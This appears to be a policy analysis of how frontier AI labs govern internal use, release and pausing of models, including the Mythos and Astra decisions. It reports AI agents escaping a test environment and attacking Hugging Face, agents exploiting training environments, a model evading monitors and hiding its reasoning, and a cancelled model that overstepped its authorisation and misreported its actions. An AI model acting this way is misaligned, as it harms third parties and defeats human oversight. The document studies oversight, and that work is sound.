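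When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, so it did not rely only on that judgement. Such a report examines whether a model with goals of its own could secretly damage the work it does, and what would prevent this. This was a sensible response to an uncertain finding, because the company did the safety work that crossing the threshold would have required without having to agree that the model had crossed it. The new policy, with its threshold for overall progress, came two weeks later. The new measure depends less on opinions about one model's fitness for a job, but it works poorly as a test of a checkpoint, because a company can measure a faster pace only after it has used the model for some time.

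### OpenAI's research intern and its High threshold

In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in the category it calls self-improvement. It had also rated o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under the current version of its framework, below High in self-improvement. Three days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern.

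The published case for the classification consists of five tests. The most realistic uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78 per cent, more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the score OpenAI had set as a sign of High capability. The other tests cover low-level code for the company's own hardware, faster training of a small language model, further training of existing open models, and data-science competitions. Astra sped up the small model's training more than Sol did, but OpenAI pointed out that this does not show that it can design and run frontier training.

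As worded, the classification and the announcement are compatible. An intern that completes well-defined tasks under direction is less capable than a mid-career engineer, who can take on a vague problem and needs little supervision. OpenAI also reported that, over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A manager would expect a good mid-career engineer to finish most half-day tasks without help.

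But the High threshold concerns the model's impact on researchers, and an assistant that needs correcting can still have a large impact. OpenAI's agents now work more hours in total than its researchers, and the company says they are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Five task scores cannot show whether the combined effect equals giving every researcher a good engineer. Testing this directly would mean comparing what researchers achieve now with what they achieved in 2024. OpenAI may lack the data to do so, since it began tracking experiments per researcher only in January 2025. The claim that Astra is below High is defensible, but there is little published evidence for it.

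Whether Astra reached High in self-improvement made little practical difference this time, because a High rating would have required security controls that Astra already needed for its biological and cyber abilities. The rating matters more as a warning. Under OpenAI's framework, by the time a model reaches High, the company should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed for Critical. Recognizing High late would leave less time to prepare.

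### What the frameworks cover inside the company

The fullest early treatment of internal deployment is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They argued that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and that this stage appeared to have no governance. They were most concerned that a company might apply a system with the wrong goals to its own AI research and lose control of what followed, or that a small group might use internal systems to gain great power without outsiders knowing. Their recommendations included extending companies' safety frameworks to internal use, writing down who may use a system and for what, and setting up a body to oversee that use. Their case rested on scenarios and comparisons with other dangerous industries, since there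 was little public evidence about what labs did internally.

The frameworks now cover some internal use. OpenAI's applies to agents that only its staff use, if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber abilities, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developers did not intend. The company can argue that the model cannot act alone for long enough to do serious harm, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitoring would catch it, or that it lacks the access it would need. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

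Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are relevant to internal use because a model that writes a lab's code has many chances to do damage. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published risk reports that cover all its deployed models together. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended its pre-release safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its advanced AI research thresholds.

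These rules depend heavily on words such as "large-scale" and "substantial". They make sense if risk grows with the number of employees who use a model. But a few employees can start many copies of an agent, and a new model can be more dangerous than its predecessors without being more capable in every way. A research model with a handful of users could easily seem too minor for the full procedure.

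### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' cyber abilities when its agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its account of the incident, OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and CyberScoop reported that the research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, did not intend to release it, and had given only a few staff access to it. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

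It is unclear who approved the tests, or whether anyone above the team that ran them had to. The framework could have applied to the research model as an internal agent, but only if somebody judged it a substantial advance, and CyberScoop describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. Anyone trying to hold OpenAI to account would need to know whether the Safety Advisory Group considered the model. If the group did not, the run shows a gap in the rules about which models need review, but if it did and let the tests go ahead, the record of its reasons would matter more.

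Containment matters more than usual when a lab tests a model for dangerous abilities. To measure the model's full abilities, testers remove protections that customers would encounter and use versions that rarely refuse. Testing only the protected version would underestimate the model, so the lab has to replace the missing protections with stronger isolation and closer monitoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes both in its plan to prevent a repeat of the incident, along with alignment and incident response.

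*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published a month after the incident, says that at the time of the tests the company did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest RL training runs, which it considered the riskiest. That choice assumed that testing a model was safer than training or deploying it, but an agent with tools can take the same actions in a test as in deployment.

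People at OpenAI also had warnings that did not lead to a halt. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from the supposedly closed environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. The main events came between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Better detection alone would not have fixed the problem, because for about six weeks some employees had information that should have stopped the work, and either they lacked the power to stop it or nobody treated the information as a reason to.

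The decisions that led to the incident began earlier, in training. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. A review before internal use might have caught a model with this tendency, but only after the company had trained it in. This is a good reason to examine behaviour as well as ability at checkpoints during training, when the rewards are still easy to change.

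The evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. It commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report is therefore an independent check on what the agents did during the attack, but much less so on how managers responded in May and June. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) had said that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's review, which is a role in the investigation rather than in deciding whether to run the tests.

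Limited access and close monitoring gave people at OpenAI a chance to intervene in the case of the model that published its contest entry. When the model did things that earlier tests had missed, the company withdrew it, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, and then restored limited access. OpenAI published its account of this on 20 July, the same day that it shut down the system its agents had compromised in the Hugging Face incident. That incident also involved persistent models that got out of their test environments, but the company did not connect the warnings to a decision.

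### New rules for internal use

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It now monitors all RL training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, as well as every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aims for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the work it covers.

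The rule about pausing is the most important change for decision rights. In June a person had to decide to stop the evaluation, and nobody did. Under the new rule, the teams on call need grounds to let the activity continue, and they are supposed to stop it if they are unsure. The rule also lets people who are awake and looking at the evidence halt the activity without waiting for an executive. Its next test is whether those teams pause expensive runs when the evidence is ambiguous, and whether their managers support them afterwards.

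Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI staff could use it. The company then restricted access for an initial period before making the model more widely available as a coding agent. It also encrypted Astra's checkpoints and paused work that did not yet meet the new standards. OpenAI reported that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour with Astra as with Sol. That is encouraging, although the count includes only behaviour the monitors noticed.

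OpenAI made these changes before updating the framework that is supposed to contain them. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and eleven days later it still described the update as future work. Meanwhile, the stricter rules existed in company announcements and internal practice, so an employee objecting that a team had broken them would have had a weaker text to cite than the published framework.

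The monitoring also depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, which is becoming less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra could follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93 per cent of cases, against 48 per cent for Sol. Astra could also solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, while Sol's limit was under four minutes. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra sometimes evaded them when told to carry out sabotage, though it could not hide long calculations from a monitor that saw everything. The first 30-minute limit starts only when the monitoring system has detected something.

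## Deciding whether to release a model

By the time a model is ready for release, a lab has tested it and its staff have often used it in their own work, so the people deciding know more about it than anyone did at earlier stages. They also face more commercial pressure, because the company has already paid for the training and a rival may be about to launch something similar. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if the release goes badly, but it cannot recall a model after publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

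### OpenAI's two reports and one decider

OpenAI's release procedure, set out in its April 2025 framework, covers every frontier model it plans to release outside the company. It also covers changes to how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further, if the earlier safety reports no longer fit. The framework concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

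Staff first write a Capabilities Report containing the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group uses this report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model that has reached the High threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways severe harm could happen, match safeguards to each one, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimate the residual risk. They must also note any important limitations in the information.

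Suppose a model can find and exploit software flaws. If a criminal opens an account and asks it for an attack, OpenAI could argue that the model will refuse and is hard to trick, or that monitoring will catch the criminal in time. But if the criminal steals the account of a security firm that has access to a less restricted version, refusals and identity checks would do little, so the argument would depend on monitoring. Reading a Safeguards Report one route to harm at a time shows where the case for release relies on a single safeguard.

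After reading both reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or different release conditions, such as a smaller group of users. It is instructed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. Outright refusal is not a listed option, but a finding that the safeguards are inadequate has the same effect if leadership accepts it.

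The chief executive or his delegate then makes the go or no-go decision, and the advisory group has little independence from him. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint or replace any of them, and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. The group cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word, by withholding its advice. The chief executive can reject advice he dislikes and appoint different advisers within a year. He also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, unless the board steps in.

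He does seem bound by the rule that OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But he also decides whether they do, so the rule mainly limits the reasons he can give. To approve a release, he has to conclude that the remaining risk is small enough, and he cannot argue instead that the benefits outweigh a large risk. A later reviewer can test his conclusion against the evidence he had. OpenAI documents the group's recommendation and reasoning, and for major releases it publishes its own reasoning, redacted where it thinks necessary. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, so some could notice if a release went against the advice.

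OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower harm threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A risk could therefore be too small to count as severe under the first framework but large enough to block a release under the second. OpenAI refers readers to the first framework for how decisions are made, and adds that the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. Reviewing a European release therefore requires checking it against both documents.

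### Anthropic's two signatures

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes its main risk assessment every three to six months rather than with each release. This risk report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Subject experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then review the draft and comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to train or release models, and send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

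A risk report has to make an argument as well as present test results. For each type of catastrophe, it describes what the models can do, how they behave, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether, and why, the benefits justify it. It also has to revisit decisions to use models internally that no earlier report covered, explain how the company made them, and discuss whether they still look reasonable. This last requirement is especially useful to a later reviewer because the company must compare what it believed at the time with what it has since learned.

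To release a model, OpenAI's leaders have to find that safeguards have made the risk small enough, while Anthropic's can acknowledge a significant risk and go ahead because they think the benefits are greater. Anthropic's approach makes it easier to be honest about risk, since nobody has to call a risk small to release a model. But a company tends to overrate the benefits of its own product, and those benefits can include the company's own ability to stay at the frontier and do safety research.

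Many releases happen between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than the ones Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts write up their findings for these analyses, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about risk. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions.

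The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. On a natural reading, both must approve a release, which would give the officer a veto, but the officer is an employee, and the chief executive could presumably replace them. The same two people propose changes to the policy, although the board must approve those changes after consulting the trust. The officer also interprets the policy, so a dispute over whether a rule applies to a release may go to someone who has already approved the release.

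Redactions limit how far anyone else can check the argument. For its alignment risk update on Mythos, Anthropic gave the redacted passages to an internal stress-testing team and to technical employees more broadly, and planned to give them to some outside reviewers. It asked the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, and readers of the public version have to rely on their answers.

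### Councils and executives at other labs

Google DeepMind gives more of the judgement to committees. Under its framework, staff prepare a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, for each threshold a model has reached. The model can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version of the framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as possible bodies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab, has led the AGI Safety Council, which concentrates on extreme risks.

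A council that can reject a safety case has more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But Google has also said the Responsibility and Safety Council informs release decisions, which suggests that someone else makes the final commercial choice. Under Google's wording, one or several of the bodies could review a model, so anyone assessing a release has to find out which council met and whether its approval was required for release or only advisory.

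Microsoft's February 2025 framework let the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to release a model. Staff had to recommend release to them and argue that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Meta's framework from the same month left the risk rating to researchers' judgement, subject to review by unnamed senior decision-makers. In August 2025, xAI relied more on numerical thresholds. One condition for deployment was that a model lie in fewer than half of the cases in an honesty test. xAI also planned to name an owner responsible for each risk, but that role does not by itself include the power to stop a release.

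| Lab | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision or must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board can reverse |
| Anthropic, usual case | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust receive the decision |
| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | The same experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must also approve |
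| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | A governance body judges the safety case | No separate body named |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | General board oversight |

### Choices in designing the procedure

A lab has to decide whether its safety experts should only advise on a release or be able to block it. If they only advise, one person weighs safety alongside customers, law, security and the good the model might do, and answers for the result. The experts may also speak more bluntly when their advice alone cannot stop an expensive launch.

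A chief executive can go ahead despite an adviser's objection, but has to persuade a safety officer who holds a veto with evidence or openly remove her. Aghion and Tirole described this use of formal power. However, a veto also gives executives more reason to appoint people who will never use it, so who chooses and can dismiss the safety officer matters at least as much as whether the officer has a veto. A lab that prefers an adviser could get some of the same benefit by requiring the chief executive to explain to the board, in writing and before the launch, any decision that goes against the advice.

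Choosing how many people must sign off involves a similar trade-off. Suppose that each signer spots a fatal flaw half the time and wrongly blocks a safe release one time in ten. With one signer, half of the flawed models get through. With two, a quarter get through, but the signers block 19 per cent of safe releases. With four, about 6 per cent get through, but the signers block 34 per cent of safe releases.

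These figures assume that the signers check independently. If the second signs because the first already has, the extra signature adds delay without adding safety. Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure needs four approvals, but the board and the trust would be reading a report that the two executives want to approve. They would be a much better check if they also saw the strongest internal criticism of the report, so it matters that Anthropic sends them the comments.

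Labs also have to choose between following a fixed rule and making an overall judgement. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with the risk report and an overall judgement. Anthropic said it dropped detailed lists of controls for future models because they had proved too rigid.

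*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches blog post, argued that the change replaced a line that could have prevented a release with one that "documents it". The post quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also noted that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it, but did not claim that one caused the other. The post overstates the change a little, because Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors. But its main point is fair, because Anthropic gave up the rule as following it became more likely to hurt the company, which is when such a rule is most valuable.

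A company can write release rules before it has a product to sell, and outsiders can see when it breaks them. But rules protect only against dangers that their authors foresaw, and even a precise rule can be a bad one. Under xAI's honesty condition, for example, a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases would have passed. People making an overall judgement can consider new evidence, but they also have the most to gain from releasing the model. A company does best to combine the two approaches, setting a few minimum conditions that leadership cannot waive and then judging whether a model that meets them is safe enough.

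### When a rival releases a risky model

Marginal-risk clauses deal with a problem that a lab cannot solve alone. If another company's model already gives attackers what they want, strict safeguards on a similar model may inconvenience honest users while protecting hardly anyone. OpenAI therefore allows itself to lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It also sets three conditions:

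1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

A simple calculation shows both the appeal of the clause and the danger. Suppose that an attacker tries two models and needs help from only one. The rival's model helps with probability *r* and the lab's own with probability *s*. If the two are independent, the chance that the attacker gets help is

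1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*).

| Rival's model helps | Lab's own model helps | Attacker gets help |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| 5% | 50% | 52.5% |

While the rival is careless, the lab can make its own model ten times as likely to help an attacker and raise the attacker's overall chance by only 4.5 percentage points. This is the argument for the clause. But relaxing the lab's safeguards also reduces what the rival can achieve by improving its own. If the lab keeps its strict safeguards, a rival that fixes its model cuts the attacker's chance from 90.5 per cent to under 10. If the lab has relaxed them, the same fix leaves the attacker with a better than even chance. Such a clause can therefore encourage a race to the bottom, because each company's weak safeguards make the other's effort look less worthwhile.

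OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent that race. It should rule out the last row of the table, where OpenAI would be less protective than its rival, but only if the company keeps comparing its safeguards with the rival's after lowering them. The first condition can fail more gradually. If five labs each made two changes, and every change raised the overall risk by 2 per cent, the total would rise by 22 per cent, although each lab might have thought its own changes made no meaningful difference.

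Rivals' models can also influence an ordinary release at OpenAI. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the three conditions do not apply to that assessment. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the group would have reached the same view without the rival's model. If not, marginal risk affected the decision, even if OpenAI never announced a change in its requirements.

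Anthropic uses the idea more broadly, to decide whether to go ahead at all when the risk from the whole industry is high. It argues that if one careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. When it relies partly on this argument, it has to compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The last requirement is especially useful because a company that says it cannot pause alone should try to make it possible for everyone to pause. However, every leading lab can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

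Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until it can match those measures. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but in a close race, people under intense pressure would have to make that decision at the time.

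### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, although its policy did not require this. Early in training, the company saw signs that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. That wider use began on 24 February. In later tests Mythos could, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a software maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

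On 7 April Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get Mythos. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

The published record does not identify who decided to hold Mythos back. In the system card, Anthropic wrote "we decided" and named nobody. The Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on how Mythos changed the company's risk assessment, but the assessment was that catastrophic risks remained low, which was not an obstacle to release. In *Claude Mythos*, his account of the system card, the blogger Zvi asked who would be the "we" deciding when more people could have access.

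The evidence of Mythos's hacking ability was strong. Anthropic published a technical account of what the model could do, and Zvi accepted it partly because large technology and security companies were cooperating and would soon have found out if it was false. The evidence that catastrophic risk was low was weaker. Mythos did so well on many of the most objective tests that they no longer measured its limits, so Anthropic relied more on trends and on the impressions of staff who had used it. Anthropic also found mistakes late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model. It concluded that Mythos had not reached the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

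Critics doubted both the need for the decision and Anthropic's right to make it. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who thought that more skilled users might achieve comparable results with smaller models and that others would soon catch up. The same article pointed out that the decision gave one company unusual power, since Anthropic was choosing who could defend themselves first. OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

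If Eriksen was right, the delay could give defenders only a little extra time. But even a few weeks help when they have to find and fix flaws in software that billions of people use, then distribute the fixes. A model that lets unskilled people carry out attacks is dangerous even if experts don't need it. The concern about power is harder to answer, because someone has to choose who gets access in any limited release. Anthropic's choice would have been easier to judge if it had published its criteria for access and explained who applied them.

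Anthropic may also have broken its own rules on publishing the risk analysis. Its policy at the time required an analysis when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical blog post, pointed out that the analysis appeared on 7 April, after some partners had already used Mythos for several weeks. Anthropic had not defined public deployment, but it seemed to count the limited access that outside organisations had from 7 April. The post argued that the earlier access should have counted too, and this is hard to dispute on the plain meaning of “public deployment”.

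A second rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant extra risks. Staff had been using Mythos for 42 days by then, but the 30 days ran from the determination, and the policy did not specify when the company had to make one. The critic was unsure whether Anthropic had broken this rule. Anthropic revised its approach to these updates in May, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), but under the July version the 30 days still begin only when the company makes its determination.

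On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic launched a new model of this class in two forms. It described Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Fortune (2026) noted that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A lot of money could therefore have been at stake when executives judged whether the safeguards were ready, though the timing does not show that the listing influenced their decision.

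Part of the new arrangement lasted only days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on 11 June that Anthropic was changing course after critics said it had quietly downgraded certain requests to its most capable model. A release decision also determines what users will experience and what the company will tell them, and public criticism can change those choices faster than a formal review.

In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited Mythos in defending the company's record and said the delay was four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The April announcement and the June launch were only nine weeks apart, so he was presumably counting from around the time staff began using the model in February. On 30 November he wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according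 to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

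## Pausing and restarting work on a model

Pausing development interrupts the work that leads to a lab's next model, whereas holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, costs the lab sales but lets its research continue. OpenAI first paused development over safety concerns in the summer of 2026, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Someone then has to decide when work can restart, when the company has already lost weeks and would like to hear that conditions are good enough.

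### From the first warning to the release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

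- find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal

OpenAI's concern at this level is that a single attacker could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

That day OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

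Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a larger pause. For two weeks, on dates it did not give, it had stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also still holding back its largest planned RL run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the release did not depend on it, but OpenAI restarted that run four days before it told the public that the current version was Critical.

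The rating took a good deal of judgement. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days along the way. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a hardened browser opened a file, and it found a way to give an ordinary account full control of a hardened operating system. The definition requires success against "many" systems, but OpenAI described only a few, so it had to extrapolate and chose the more cautious rating.

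OpenAI gave several reasons for stopping work. In September it said it had paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. In August it had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that he also told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

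The reason for a pause determines what would justify ending it. If the training systems were insecure, better isolation might be enough. If the models were misbehaving, isolation would only limit the damage, and the company would also need evidence that the next model behaves better.

### What stopped and what continued

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped them right after the Hugging Face incident, then let them resume case by case |
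| RL training on the latest models intended for deployment | Stopped it for two weeks |
| Largest planned RL run | Held it back until 28 August |
| Other work with Astra or on cyber abilities that fell below the new security standard | Stopped it until it met the standard |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still held them back on 1 September |
| Other smaller-scale training and testing | Continued under stricter controls |
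| Other research and work on customer products | Continued |

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so in principle the pause shifted effort towards safety as well as slowing work overall. It is hard to say how large the pause was, because OpenAI's announcements did not include the share of research compute that stood idle or moved to other work. OpenAI wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training", while Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* described a pause in much of the company's model development.

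In its announcements, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not name who ordered the pause or who approved the restart. Pachocki briefed reporters on 18 August, and Altman gave his explanation on X. On 1 September, Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems, spoke for the company. Any of them may have taken part in the decisions, but their public statements do not show that they did. OpenAI did not say whether the restart went through the framework's usual steps, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by the chief executive or his delegate.

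OpenAI's later description of the process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), also does not specify which restarts must go to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It says that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from internal use to release, and that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee.

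### Did the rule work?

The framework's rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

There is a good case that the rule worked. OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, when no model was close to these abilities, and nearly three years later the company cited it when it stopped expensive work. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure about Astra, and it told the public within a day. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that pacing does not mean a delay of fixed length.

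On a less favourable reading, OpenAI wrote the conditions for restarting as it went along. The company halted only parts of development, although the instruction was to halt it all. On 7 August the Critical standard had not been published, and the people who had to meet the new standard worked for the company writing it. The promised update to the framework was not ready either, and OpenAI was still working on it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, was not that update, since OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

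The conditions for restarting also seem to have changed during the pause. On 18 August OpenAI said it was running smaller experiments to assess how models behave, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with the large run. On 1 September it said it had restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place, and described the delay as time spent raising standards for the training environment. OpenAI published encouraging results for Astra. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. But OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment it had wanted before restarting, or whether a worse result would have kept the run on hold.

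The wording of the rule made this easier. OpenAI had to halt until it had *specified* adequate safeguards, which a company could do quickly if it already knew what it wanted to write. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that reduce the risk during development, so writing them down would not have been enough to continue safely. But the framework's only requirement to halt ends once the safeguards are specified.

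The threshold worked well for triggering a pause but was a poor guide to restarting. Continuing some work was defensible, because a lab that stops every experiment cannot test whether its new safeguards work. But the framework has no exception for such work, so OpenAI had to decide for itself during the pause which experiments could continue.

The company has since also held back a model when no threshold required it to. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. The timing made the decision embarrassing, which is some evidence that it was sincere. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, was more cautious. He told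 Axios after the August pause that how long such restraint lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Six months before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause. Its main reason was the argument that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. It also uses this argument for marginal risk.

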